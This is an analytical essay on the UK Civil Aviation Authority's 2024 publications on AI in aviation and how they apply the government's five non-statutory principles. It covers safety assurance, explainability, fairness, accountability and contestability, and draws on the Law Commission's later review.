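# The UK Civil Aviation Authority's 2024 approach to AI and the government's five principles

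## What the government asked of regulators, and what the CAA published

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) is the United Kingdom's aviation regulator. According to the Department for Transport's *Civil Aviation Authority review* (2023), its work covers safety, security, airspace, consumer rights, spaceflight and economic regulation, and Parliament sets its powers. In 2024 the CAA published a series of documents on artificial intelligence (AI), covering both AI that airlines, manufacturers and air traffic controllers might use and AI that the CAA might use itself. It based them on five principles that the UK government had proposed for AI in every sector.

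In February 2024, ministers asked a group of regulators to explain publicly, by 30 April, what they were doing about AI. The CAA was not in the group and seems not to have replied. Readers have to find its approach in two other documents: a short paper on the principles, published before the deadline, and a strategy, published about seven months after it.

### Five principles without a statute

The policy began with the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal policy statement) that Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It proposed that existing regulators interpret five principles and apply them in their own fields, without a new AI regulator or AI law. They cover safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the context;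 fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The government reasoned that the risk of an AI system depends mostly on its use. A chatbot poses very different dangers when it gives medical advice than when it summarises an article, and the government thought a regulator that knows the sector could distinguish between such uses better than a general statute could. Ministers also feared that new legal requirements would hold back innovation. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, but said they would drop the idea if the arrangement worked without it. The principles were therefore guidance for the CAA, while existing aviation law continued to bind it and the companies it oversees.

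The UK government's consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (6 February 2024), kept the principles and left them non-statutory. Ministers said they would keep reviewing whether the principles should remain non-statutory, and that regulators' published plans would help them decide. According to the response, the CAA, together with Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, was working on an AI strategy for publication "later this year".

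### The February letters

Ministers wrote to the regulators individually, and the signatories varied. The *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications* came only from Donelan's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Kemi Badenoch, then Secretary of State for Business and Trade, signed the letter to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with Donelan. That letter is dated 14 February, although the response of 6 February already refers to the government having written.

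The response summarises the request as four items: the steps a regulator was taking in line with the white paper; the AI risks in its sector and what it was doing about them; its current capability compared with what it needed; and its plans for the next 12 months. Donelan and Badenoch (2024) covered these in much more detail, under eight topics, in an annex to *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*. They wanted an account of the regulator's enabling legislation and how it applies to AI, and concrete examples of action on the principles where possible. To show capability, they suggested giving the number of people working partly or fully on AI and the budget for that work. None of this was compulsory. The ministers left form and substance to each regulator, as an independent body, and let it refer to material it had already published.

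On 1 May the government published the replies. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists 13 regulators:

- Finance and competition: the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the CMA
- Energy: the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets (Ofgem) and the Office for Nuclear Regulation
- Communications and data: the Office of Communications (Ofcom) and the Information Commissioner's Office
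- Health and safety: the Health and Safety Executive and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency
- Education: the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual) and the Office for Standards in Education, Children's Services and Skills (Ofsted)
- Law and rights: the Legal Services Board and the Equality and Human Rights Commission

Neither the CAA nor any other transport regulator is among the 13. A law firm's account on LexBlog, a site for legal commentary, lists the same 13 as the regulators that received letters, so the CAA probably received no request, rather than ignoring one. Ministers gave no reason for this. The CAA already had a strategy on the way, but that is unlikely to be the reason, because Ofgem did too and still received a letter.

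The CAA could still have published an update voluntarily. In the UK government's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* (2024), the page that carries the letters, ministers described the recipients as an "initial set" and encouraged all regulatory bodies to consider publishing updates. The department took the same position in its answer to a parliamentary question, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, and added that neither the white paper nor the response referred to specific regulators. The response does name the CAA and several others as examples, so the department presumably meant that neither document fixed a list of regulators that had to act.

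There is no sign that the CAA took up the invitation. It published no letter or statement in spring 2024 described as the kind of update ministers wanted, though it may have written to the department privately. The "response" in the title of its November strategy is to AI-enabled automation, not to the ministers' request. The strategy cites the government's paper of 6 February but not the letters or their deadline.

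### The CAA's documents of 2024

The CAA's publications on AI belong to its own project, which its Innovation Hub had started before the letters went out. Each has a number in the Civil Aviation Publication (CAP) series.

- January: the CAA's *Speaking a Common Language* (2024), CAP2966, on terminology. The CAA's web page gives 29 January for version 1.
- February: the CAA's *Building Trust in AI* (2024), CAP2970, on the five principles.
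- August: the CAA's *Summary of the responses from the Strategy for AI Survey 2024* (2024), CAP3022, with a version date of 5 August.
- August: the CAA's *AI in Aviation* (2024), CAP3019, an outlook on the technology. The version now online, of 12 August, corrects an earlier one.
- November: the strategy, CAP3064. In the main document the CAA (2024) set out a common framework. Part A (CAP3064A), the CAA's *Strategy for Regulating AI and Advanced Automation in Aerospace* (2024), deals with the industry, and in Part B (CAP3064B) the CAA turned to its own use of AI. A further item, CAP3064C, has a version date of 27 November on the CAA's site.

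In its terminology paper, the CAA separates three terms that people in the industry often use interchangeably. Automation is the use of technology to reduce the need for human intervention in a task. Autonomy is the degree to which a system operates without human oversight and control. The CAA borrowed a six-level scale for autonomy from an international group of drone regulators, and it runs from manual operation to a machine that no human can interrupt. AI is one means of automating a task, so a system can be fully autonomous without containing any AI.

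Other sources give different dates for some of these documents, mostly because the CAA's web pages show the date of the current version, which may not be the date of first publication. CAP2970 has "February 2024" on its cover, and the name of one CAA file of the paper includes the date 6 February. The AI Standards Hub's *Building trust in AI* (2024), an entry in a British catalogue of AI standards and policies, gives 7 March. The CAA shows that date for version 1.2, so the Hub has probably mistaken a revision for the original. If the file name is right, the paper was ready on the day of the government's response and eight days before the date on the CMA's letter, so the CAA cannot have written it as an answer to the letters. The text fits the earlier date, since it describes the five principles as something the white paper "proposes". Both 6 February and 7 March are well before 30 April.

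The survey summary's publication date is also unclear. A footnote in the main strategy document dates the summary to March 2024, but the survey stayed open until 29 March, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). A CAA notice in the UK Flight Safety Committee (UKFSC) bulletin *Airline Operations* announced the summary and the technology outlook together in August. March appears to be the date of the consultation, and August the date of publication.

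November is a better date for the strategy than December. All three main parts have November on the cover, and the CAA released a podcast episode about the strategy, CAA On Air's *AI in aerospace* (2024), on 28 November. The AI Standards Hub's *The CAA’s strategy for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) gives 3 December, which is the date of version 1.3.2 of Part A on the CAA's site. An earlier version, 1.3.1, still exists and has November on its cover. The CAA's *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter from its chair to ministers, also dates the strategy to December.

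### Where the principles came from

The CAA also made a historical claim that needs correcting. In CAP2970, it credited the five principles to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, and said the white paper was based on the OECD's "2018 analysis". In Part A of the strategy, it wrote that the OECD published its principles in 2018.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives different dates. An OECD committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's Council adopted the principles on 22 May 2019. The phrase "2018 analysis" could just about describe the experts' early work, but the publication date in Part A is off by a year. The CAA correctly expected the OECD to refresh its guidance in 2024, and the Council revised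 the text on 3 May 2024.

The UK's five principles differ from the OECD's five. The OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, has no UK counterpart. The OECD includes fairness in a broader principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Contestability is a separate principle in the UK, but the OECD's current text includes it under transparency, so that people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. In CAP2970, the CAA accurately calls the two sets "similar" but wrongly states on the same page that the OECD first created "these 5 AI principles".

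### The request against the record

Nobody appears to have asked the CAA for an update, so it would be unfair to criticise it for missing the deadline. The ministers' annex is still a useful measure of how much the public could have known about the CAA's approach by 30 April, when the CAA's published AI series consisted of CAP2966 and CAP2970.

| What ministers suggested | In public by 30 April | Added in the November strategy |
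|---|---|---|
| Enabling legislation and its bearing on AI | Scattered references to air traffic, drone and data protection rules | Discussion of where aviation law may need to change |
| Steps to adopt the principles | All five, in a version for aviation, with four worked examples | A plan for a central AI team to oversee them |
| Guidance on the principles and existing law | None; CAA teams were to develop policy later | None; a plan to map regulations and standards |
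| Risks in the sector | Hazards within the four examples | A general account, including human factors and liability |
| Overlaps and work with other regulators | An acknowledgement of their advice on the principles | Plans for cooperation, including with the CMA |
| Present capability against need | None | A first assessment, without staff numbers or a budget |
| Plans for the next 12 months | A strategy in the summer, in two parts | A programme of work up to 2028 |

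The CAA had made the most progress on the principles themselves. CAP2970 applies each of them to four systems: collision avoidance for drones, automated air traffic management, the sorting of safety reports, and the writing of exam questions for pilots. General government principles are rarely explained in this much practical detail. But the examples are illustrations, and where they concern the CAA's own work they mostly describe what it "could" do, whereas ministers had hoped for examples of action already taken.

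The early papers cover risk in less detail. The CAA described two features of AI from the white paper, autonomy and adaptivity, as a "big concern" for a safety regulator. Autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for an outcome, and adaptivity makes it hard to explain why a system behaved as it did. The papers available in April included no survey of where in aviation these problems were most pressing.

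The largest gap was in reporting on capability. Some of the 13 regulators were quite open about theirs, judging by the summaries on LexBlog. Ofcom reported more than 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission said its work was limited by a budget that had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016. The CAA had published nothing comparable by the deadline. In November it assessed its readiness against the eight elements that the International Civil Aviation Organization expects of a national oversight system, which is more thorough than a headcount. But neither the main document nor Part A shows how many people the CAA had working on AI or how much money it had for that work.

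In April the CAA published a one-page forward look, in which it mainly promised a strategy by the summer. When the strategy appeared, more than half of the 12 months that ministers had asked about had passed.

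## Safety and transparency: what an AI system must show

The four systems to which the CAA applied each principle in CAP2970 would work as follows:

- **Detect and avoid for remotely piloted aircraft.** An aircraft with no pilot on board senses other traffic and manoeuvres away from it.
- **Automated air traffic management.** Software takes over some or all of the work of the controllers at an air navigation service provider, an organisation that runs air traffic control.
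- **Sorting of mandatory occurrence reports.** The law requires people in aviation to report events that could affect safety. Software would sort these reports and extract the safety issues in them.
- **Generation of licensing questions.** Software writes questions for the theory exams that pilots take.

Other organisations would run the first two systems under the CAA's oversight, while the last two are tools for the CAA's own work. In Part B of its strategy, the CAA accepted that its own use of AI must meet the standards it expects of industry, so the principles ought to apply equally to all four.

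### Safety, security and robustness

The CAA summarised the first principle as "No harm to people, things, or environment." In its longer description, the CAA wrote that an AI application should work appropriately in normal and foreseeable use, under misuse, and in adverse conditions. The people responsible should identify, assess and manage its risks, and be able to analyse its whole lifecycle if there is an inquiry.

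The CAA did not define "safe", "secure" and "robust" separately, but its examples distinguish them fairly well. An AI tool that reads medical scans is safe if it does not lead to wrong treatment, secure if nobody can get at the patients' data, and robust if it stays reliable when the scans are imperfect. For detect and avoid, safety means meeting a target for collisions and for loss of separation (two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow). Security means that nobody can alter the system, on purpose or by mistake, and robustness means that it copes with changes in weather, visibility, traffic density and the behaviour of others.

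All three require what the CAA calls assurance, which consists of a clearly defined target level and a method of demonstrating that the system always meets it. For example, if a drone has two near misses in a year of trials, its developer cannot show that it is safe enough until someone decides how many near misses are acceptable.

Assurance covers the AI system, but the organisation that operates it also has a safety management system, a standing process in which staff look for hazards, judge how serious they are and put controls in place. The CAA expects AI to bring new risks and wants operators to handle them through this process. An airline or air navigation service provider would therefore add AI to the hazards it already manages, without having to set up a separate AI procedure.

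### The air traffic case

In air traffic management, for example, software might space out the arrivals at a busy airport. Closer spacing lets more aircraft land each hour but leaves less room for error. The CAA wants the system to meet its target levels for loss of separation and collision risk, and to give these priority over throughput and airspace use.

Developers can program such a priority in several ways, with different results. If the software simply minimised risk first, it would ground every aircraft, because that prevents all mid-air collisions. If it calculated a single score, with points for each landing and a penalty for risk, enough extra landings could outweigh a real danger. The sensible reading is that the safety target is a limit, so the software may choose the plan with the most landings only from the plans that meet the target.

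Much then depends on the target, for which CAP2970 gives no figure. The record of human controllers is the obvious starting point. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, took roughly this approach in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). Where AI replaces human decisions or older software, developers must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is at least equivalent overall.

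The system must also meet the target across the whole range of weather, visibility, traffic density and behaviour. Good results on a quiet, clear morning are weak evidence that it will meet the target on a stormy evening when many pilots want to change course at once. Dividing each of those four conditions into ten levels would give 10,000 combinations, before considering where the aircraft are.

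The CAA's treatment of security is less clear for air traffic management. It lists two "security hazards": aircraft that enter airspace without cooperating, and traffic that does not comply with advisories. But a pilot may fail to comply simply by mishearing an instruction, and robustness already covers coping with unexpected behaviour. The air traffic list also omits software tampering, which is the only security concern in the drone case, so a developer would be wise to read the two lists together.

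### Frozen models and online learning

In Part A of the strategy, the CAA named two main regulatory challenges: how people and AI work together, and how to assure that AI is robust. AI can do more complex tasks than conventional software, which makes it harder to prove that AI will behave safely in every scenario. Some systems can also keep changing after they enter service.

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets to fit patterns in data. The CAA distinguished two ways of using such models. A frozen model, which the CAA called "deterministic", keeps the same parameters while in use, and engineers can retrain it only offline. A model that learns online, which it called "non-deterministic", continues to adjust its parameters during operation. The CAA found that the industry, standards bodies and other regulators were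 concentrating on deterministic models. It considered this reasonable because a developer has a much better chance of showing that a system is safe if its behaviour is predictable.

The preference is sound, but the labels are wrong. A system is deterministic if the same input and the same internal state always produce the same output. Many frozen models are not deterministic. For example, a language model with fixed parameters can generate words partly at random, so the same request gives a different answer each time. The CAA's own exam case would probably need similar randomness, since a generator that always produced the same question would be of little use.

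Online learning can also be fully deterministic. A drone might keep an estimate of how far the wind is pushing it and, after each measurement, move that estimate one tenth of the way towards the new value. If the estimate is 10 and the next measurement is 20, the new estimate is always 11. But a second drone that started at 10 and measured 0 would now have an estimate of 9, and the two drones would respond differently to the same situation. This is difficult for a regulator because each machine's behaviour depends on its history, which nobody knows at the time of approval.

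Assessors therefore need to know whether the system in service is still the one they examined. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses terms that suit this question better. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which is dynamic. A designer can assure each version of a learned system before it enters service, and can use flight data to train the next version, which then goes through assurance too. A designer can't qualify every version of a learning system, so must assure the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a research topic and thinks it may need new rules, such as recurrent certification. But the FAA also describes learned systems as "deterministic" in one place and refers to "the stochastic nature of AI" in another, so the confusion is not unique to the CAA.

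A frozen model's parameters stay the same while its environment changes, so a detect and avoid system trained before delivery drones were widespread may perform badly once they are common. The FAA would deal with such changes through monitoring in service, as it does for conventional systems. Updates would help, but each one needs new assurance, which limits how often the model can be updated. The CAA also wrote that frozen systems are predictable only "under certain conditions and assumptions". The Military Aviation Authority specifies one such condition, recommending that early systems use fixed models within a defined range of operation. It also suggests surrounding them with safety monitors, built by traditional methods, that limit what the whole system can do.

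The CAA said only that the ongoing assurance of learning software "is yet to be determined", which does not amount to a ban on online learning. For safety-critical uses, the effect is probably much the same as a ban for now, because a developer would have no accepted way to show that the software is safe.

### How much explanation, and for whom

The CAA's second principle covers transparency and explainability. Broadly, transparency means being open about how a system is used and how it works, and explainability means being able to give reasons for what it did. Organisations should say clearly when, how and why they use AI and explain how it makes decisions, in enough detail and quickly enough for the risks involved. A person should also be able to trace and explain individual decisions and outcomes. In CAP3064C, a brochure issued with the strategy, the CAA described the principle as understanding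 where AI is used in a system, how it works there, and why it makes specific decisions.

In the drone case, the CAA expects the manufacturer to describe how the system functions in every operating mode. The remote pilot and the operator should be able to learn when, how and why the aircraft manoeuvred, at the time and afterwards, and the system should record what it detected and decided. For air traffic management, the provider should document where the software works alone and where it works alongside controllers, as well as the hazards and the effects on the people involved. The software should also be explainable enough for a human to "manage by exception", stepping in only when something unusual happens. This is demanding because a controller who has not been directing the traffic has to understand the problem within seconds. A complete log would be more useful to an investigator than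 to that controller.

The CAA suggests explaining how its own tools extract safety information from occurrence reports, and documenting the sources its software uses to generate exam questions.

The CAA's "key point" is that these demands should grow with risk. It then says that the degree of transparency and explainability depends on the software's complexity. But complexity affects how much explanation people can get, rather than how much they need given the risk. An exam question generator may be very complex, but its mistakes are unlikely to cause deaths. Systems like detect and avoid are the hard cases because both their risk and their complexity may be high.

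In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly said that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and that the effort put into assurance should match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. Where someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. On this view, if examiners checked every AI-written question before use, it would matter much less whether anyone understood how the software wrote it.

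### Refusing a system that nobody can explain

According to the CAA, "it may be proposed" that a high-risk system without sufficient explainability or transparency will not get approval. The CAA expected the level of acceptance to change as new ways of explaining complex systems appear. Its tentative wording is best read as a warning to developers rather than a rule the CAA had adopted.

A good argument against such a rule is that passengers need a system that works, and a developer might be able to show that it does through extensive testing, even if nobody can say why it works. The FAA gives this view some support. Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every part of a design and trace it back to a requirement. A neural network may consist of thousands of numerical weights that nobody can trace in this way, and the FAA suggests that extensive stress testing of the AI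 component, with further tests of the whole system and aircraft, may help to make up for this.

Showing by testing alone that an AI system is safe can take a very large number of flight hours. If a system completes *n* independent hours of flight without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Meeting a hypothetical target of one dangerous failure in ten million flight hours would therefore require about 30 million hours without a failure, or 1,000 drones flying day and night for almost three and a half years. The conditions would have to match real service throughout, and a significant update to the model could invalidate much of the result. Simulation is far quicker, but assessors need evidence that the simulator is realistic.

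The Military Aviation Authority also considers it infeasible, without doing the arithmetic, to test correct performance in all foreseeable conditions. It says such testing is no substitute for "appropriate development assurance", meaning evidence about how the developer specified, built and checked the system. This is a strong argument against relying on testing alone, but it does not show that a system must be explainable. A developer could have excellent training data, a disciplined process, years of trials and a conventional monitor that overrides dangerous commands, and still be unable to explain the network's weights.

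The argument depends on what "sufficiently explainable" means, which the CAA did not define. A drone could display "descending, traffic ahead at the same height" and keep full records, meeting much of what the CAA asks for in CAP2970's drone case, while its inner workings remained obscure. The display and records would help the remote pilot and any later investigation, but would do little for an assessor who wants to know how the drone will behave in an untested situation, which requires some understanding of the design. Explanations for pilots may also become less relevant. EASA (2026) has extended its proposed guidance to advanced automation, including operations where the human user may not be present.

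In Part A, the CAA listed explainability among the methods for establishing trust, along with verification, validation, testing and transparency. This suggests strong evidence of one kind might compensate for weak evidence of another, though the CAA did not say so. It did admit that these methods "are not yet mature for most applications of AI in aerospace", and that this gap needs filling before trust can be built effectively. Testing is one of these immature methods, which weakens the case for approving an opaque system on its test results. Refusing to approve such a system seems right where only the AI can prevent a collision, but an absolute requirement for explanation would be harder to defend where an independent, well-understood safeguard limits the damage.

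### Can software never overlook a safety concern?

The CAA wants a system for occurrence reports that accurately identifies and categorises safety issues, "ensuring that concerns are never overlooked". The system should handle differences in writing style between people and organisations, and the CAA could check its results against human knowledge. These aims are reasonable, except that never overlooking a concern is too much to expect.

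Software of this kind is usually a statistical classifier. It scores each report on how likely it is to contain a serious concern, and staff choose a threshold above which a report goes to a specialist. With a lower threshold, specialists see more of the serious reports but also more harmless ones.

In a February 2026 letter, the CAA's chair told ministers that the CAA received about 60,000 occurrence reports in 2024, or about 5,000 a month. On its website, the CAA says it receives "tens of thousands" a month, which is hard to reconcile with the letter. The following example uses the letter's total. All the other figures are illustrative, including the assumption that 1,200 reports, or 2%, contain a serious concern.

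| Threshold | Serious concerns caught | Serious concerns missed | False alarms | Reports for specialists to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,140 (95%) | 60 | 588 | 1,728 |
| Medium | 1,188 (99%) | 12 | 2,940 | 4,128 |
| Low | 1,199 (99.9%) | 1 | 17,640 | 18,839 |
| None: send everything | 1,200 (100%) | 0 | 58,800 | 60,000 |

A classifier that catches 99% of the serious reports would be impressive but would still miss one a month. The only setting that guarantees it misses none is one that sends every report to a specialist. That would make sorting the reports pointless, and a tired specialist could still overlook something.

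Checking for misses is also difficult. At the medium threshold, the software would set aside 55,872 reports, including 12 serious ones. If staff read a random 1,000 of those, about four times in five they would find none of the 12 and might wrongly conclude that the software missed nothing. Staff could check better by coding a large batch of reports without seeing the software's answers, then comparing the two. Even if the batch contained 1,000 serious reports and the software caught them all, by the same 3/*n* rule its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or three or four serious reports a year.

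How much a lost report matters depends on what the reports are for. The CAA mainly wants to spot emerging trends, so if 200 crews report the same faulty runway light, losing two of the reports does no harm. Losing a single report of a new kind of fault is more serious, and a classifier may be most likely to get such a report wrong because its training data contained nothing similar.

Part A uses the same absolute language, saying the CAA must be "absolutely certain" that AI involved in flying an aircraft will never make a wrong decision. No pilot, controller or conventional computer meets that standard. That standard also conflicts with the CAA's own definition of assurance, which starts from a target level. For occurrence reports, the target could be a maximum miss rate for serious concerns, no higher than the current rate among staff, which the CAA would first have to measure.

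## Fairness, accountability and contestability: duties to people and organisations

The CAA's last three principles cover how an AI system treats the people and companies it affects, who is accountable for it, and how someone who loses out can object. They would apply, for example, if air traffic software kept every aircraft safely apart but sent the same airline to the back of the queue all day.

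### Fairness beyond personal bias

Under the CAA's definition of fairness in CAP2970, developers and users of AI should comply with the laws and regulations that apply to it, and the AI must not discriminate against individuals or organisations or "somehow create unfair commercial outcomes". The paper's one-line summary is much narrower, covering only bias and unfair treatment "based on who you are", and its example is facial recognition that misidentifies people because of their skin colour.

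The full definition covers companies as well as people. In the air traffic case, the CAA wants the software to operate without letting a single airline unfairly monopolise the airspace. This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the software minimises total passenger delay, and two aircraft reach a runway together, one carrying 180 people and the other 50. Whichever lands second waits two minutes. Landing the small aircraft first causes 360 passenger-minutes of delay and landing the large one first causes 100, so the software always puts the large one first. If one airline flies the large aircraft and a regional rival flies the small ones, the rival waits every time, even though each decision is defensible by itself and the software has no data on anybody's race or sex.

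The CAA did not say when a monopoly becomes unfair. An airline with 60% of an airport's flights will naturally use about 60% of the nearby airspace, so its share of use is a poor test of unfairness. Average delay per flight would be a better test, but an airline that schedules most of its flights at the busiest hour will have longer delays under any system, so a provider would have to compare delays for flights that arrived in similar conditions.

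Fairness in the CAA's own two tools also has little to do with personal characteristics. The CAA suggests standard criteria and regular audits for the software that sorts occurrence reports, and it wants exam questions that do not favour particular topics or aviation specialties. Bias in the sorting software could affect safety. If developers trained it mostly on airline reports and it scored private pilots' reports too low, the CAA would learn less about hazards to light aircraft.

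The part of the definition about legal compliance looks redundant. In the drone case, the fairness requirement is only that the system should comply with drone regulations, product standards and the Rules of the Air. Manufacturers and operators already have those duties, and a non-statutory principle can't make them more binding. The CAA itself compares keeping AI up to date with the law to keeping any other system up to date with it.

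It may still be useful as a checklist. The CAA's examples of relevant law range from air traffic regulations to data protection, and an engineer who knows air traffic regulations well may never have studied data protection. AI can also be harder to update when the law changes. If a right-of-way rule changes, a programmer can often edit conventional software directly, while a trained model may need new data, retraining and fresh assurance. But compliance is a weak test of fairness, because a delivery company could obey the Rules of the Air and still send every noisy flight over the same few streets.

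The wording on discrimination and commercial outcomes adds more because it can apply where no specific rule exists. The CAA already has to reflect the needs of all airspace users equitably, according to *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The fairness principle extends a similar expectation to an air traffic provider's software, but the CAA would still need an existing legal power to act on a complaint.

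### The operator's responsibility

Fairness concerns the AI system, while accountability and governance concern the organisations behind it. The CAA expects these organisations to keep the system working properly throughout its life, to create, operate and maintain it under the applicable regulations, and to show this through their actions and decisions. Compliance with the law therefore appears under both principles, but an inspector would assess fairness by looking at what the software does, and accountability by looking at the organisation's roles, procedures, committees and oversight. In the CAA's example of a delivery drone that crashes, the customer should know whom to hold accountable, and the drone company should have clear oversight of its AI.

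Aviation law already assigns many of these duties to the "operator", who is legally responsible for governance, safety reporting and training, among other things. For commercial passenger flights, the Law Commission lists duties such as having adequate means for the planned operations, using qualified staff and running a safety management system. An airline keeps these duties even if it buys a better autopilot.

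The CAA wants to keep it that way. It wrote that putting AI into such a role "should not predispose the application of existing legal responsibilities", an odd wording that probably means AI should not displace them. This is a sensible starting point, because a regulator or an injured person then knows whom to approach before anyone has worked out what the software did.

### Can an air traffic system be accountable?

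One of the CAA's examples seems to conflict with this. For automated air traffic management (ATM), the CAA wants clear procedures for allocating accountability for a hazardous incident, depending on the system's level of autonomy. Accountability could fall to the human using the system, the flight crew or "the ATM system itself".

Software can't hold a certificate, pay compensation or appear in court, so if the system alone were accountable for a collision, in practice nobody would be. The list also leaves out the air navigation service provider that chose the software and the manufacturer that built it. The list is therefore hard to reconcile with CAP2970's own summary of the principle as "Someone responsible for AI's actions."

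A more charitable reading is that the CAA was thinking about causes. If the software sends two aircraft to the same height and a controller has four seconds to notice, an investigator may reasonably conclude that the software failed, not the controller. That finding protects the controller from unfair blame and helps engineers identify what to repair. But it does not settle who is accountable for the failure, so the procedures should name a person or company who is.

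The Law Commission explains that, under existing law, air traffic and air navigation providers must have measures in place to cover liabilities from their services. If they use another provider's services, they must also arrange with that provider how to divide liability. The CAA could have avoided the problem by writing "the provider of the ATM system".

### The Law Commission's review

In Part A of its strategy, the CAA acknowledged that autonomy would complicate liability, which it said had rested mainly on people such as pilots and controllers. It listed factors to consider, including whether investigators can explain what a system did, how far humans can intervene, and the roles of developers, manufacturers and operators. It looked to the Law Commission for the legal work. The CAA and the Department for Transport had asked the Commission to review the law on drones, small passenger aircraft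 that take off vertically, and the air traffic services both would need.

The Law Commission (2024) began with a consultation on the aircraft in February 2024, and its aims included attributing civil and criminal liability. A second consultation, on traffic management, ran from 16 April to 18 July 2025 and received 23 responses (Law Commission, 2026). The Commission published its final report, with 38 numbered recommendations, on 20 May 2026.

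The CAA's terminology has six levels of autonomy, but the Law Commission uses a single test. A flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Anyone who can change the aircraft's course, even if they would do so only in exceptional cases, is a remote pilot. The commission recommended keeping this definition because it makes clear who is responsible.

That clarity could be hard on the remote pilot. Someone who supervises 20 drones and looks at each in turn for ten seconds will return to the first after 200 seconds, yet would be the responsible pilot of all 20 throughout. The commission thought that flying several aircraft at once would need extra safeguards, and it left the CAA to decide case by case whether to limit the number. Whether the rule is reasonable will depend a lot on those limits.

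When nobody can intervene, responsibility shifts towards the operator. Under current rules for medium-risk flights, the operator of an autonomous drone must assign someone the duties a remote pilot would otherwise have, such as avoiding collisions. The commission saw little sense in assigning them to somebody who can't act during the flight. It recommended instead that the operator should have to use a drone that can meet those requirements itself.

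For autonomous flights with passengers, the commission considered moving the pilot's duties to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a new "flight supervisor", who could not steer the aircraft but could be responsible for tasks such as pre-flight checks and safety briefings. It thought there was too much uncertainty to make a formal recommendation, but it preferred to give the duties to the operator, who could delegate the practical work while remaining legally responsible for the safety of the whole operation.

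### Who pays when something goes wrong

The CAA's account of liability resting on pilots and controllers is misleading about compensation, because aviation has strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove fault. The Law Commission explains that the Montreal Convention of 1999 covers death or injury to passengers and damage to baggage and cargo. Domestic law makes aircraft owners, or those who lease aircraft long term, strictly liable for damage to third parties on the ground. A passenger injured by a software failure therefore need not show whether the programmer, the controller or the pilot was to blame. The commission expects these rules to keep working for uncrewed aircraft. Some consultees doubted that the minimum compensation for passengers would be enough in future, but they preferred to update the convention for all aircraft.

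Strict liability covers only certain kinds of harm, so the regional airline at the back of the queue could not use it to recover lost business. People may also want to sue the manufacturer for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The commission thinks both areas of law need a general review because of AI, and it started a separate project on product liability in 2025. How much a developer should pay for its software's mistakes therefore remains unsettled.

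Traffic management for drones is the closest real equivalent to the CAA's accountable "system", since it will probably be digital and have no human controller. The commission recommended changing the law so that the CAA can certify the companies that provide it, and said these companies should face the same liability requirements as existing air traffic providers. It also recommended making it an offence to provide such a service with equipment the CAA has not approved.

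It took a similar approach to deliberate deception, proposing that someone who deploys an automated system to send false information that endangers an aircraft should be guilty of an offence even if the system composed the message. These proposals always assign responsibility for the software's actions to a person or a company, which the passage in CAP2970 fails to do.

None of this became law when the commission published it. The government was to give an interim response within six months and a full one within a year, by May 2027.

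### Outcomes and outputs

Under the fifth principle, contestability and redress, individuals and organisations should have clear routes to dispute harmful outcomes or decisions that AI generates. The CAA applies this to outcomes rather than to every "functional output". In its example, a system that adjusted an aircraft's control surfaces every nanosecond would produce a billion outputs a second, and nobody could contest each one. But if their combined effect was to pitch the aircraft up and turn it left by 35 degrees to avoid a collision, people would probably need to be able to contest that manoeuvre, particularly after an incident.

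No real control surface could move a billion times a second, but the point holds at realistic speeds. At 100 adjustments a second, a ten-second turn involves 1,000 outputs but only one outcome that matters to anyone else.

To judge whether the turn was justified, an investigator still needs the system's outputs as evidence of what it detected and when it acted. This is why the CAA links contestability closely to transparency. The Law Commission recommended compulsory flight data recorders for autonomous drones and autonomous passenger aircraft.

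A harmful outcome can also be a pattern across many decisions. An airline would not dispute a single two-minute delay, but it might well dispute 5,000 of them if its rival had none. A complaints process that considered each landing separately would miss the pattern, so an air traffic provider would need to accept complaints about how its software behaves over months.

### Disputes in flight and afterwards

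In the drone case, the CAA wants operators, other airspace users, authorities and the public to be able to question and contest the system's decisions. For air traffic management, it wants a user-friendly way to raise disputes. It does not say when people could raise these challenges, although the timing matters a great deal.

Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined speed of 400 knots cover five kilometres in about 24 seconds, so any appeal has to wait until they have landed. During the flight, people need a way to override the system or refuse its instruction. This power has to be limited because, as the Law Commission notes, controlled airspace needs a single authority to prevent conflicting instructions.

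Aviation already has extensive arrangements for reporting occurrences, investigating incidents and resolving safety issues. The CAA pointed to these in Part A and expected AI to have a large effect on them, though it had not yet assessed how. The purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. It may establish that a drone turned the wrong way, but anyone who wants compensation has to rely on the liability rules. CAP2970 adds that manufacturers and air traffic providers should give disputes priority over work unrelated to safety.

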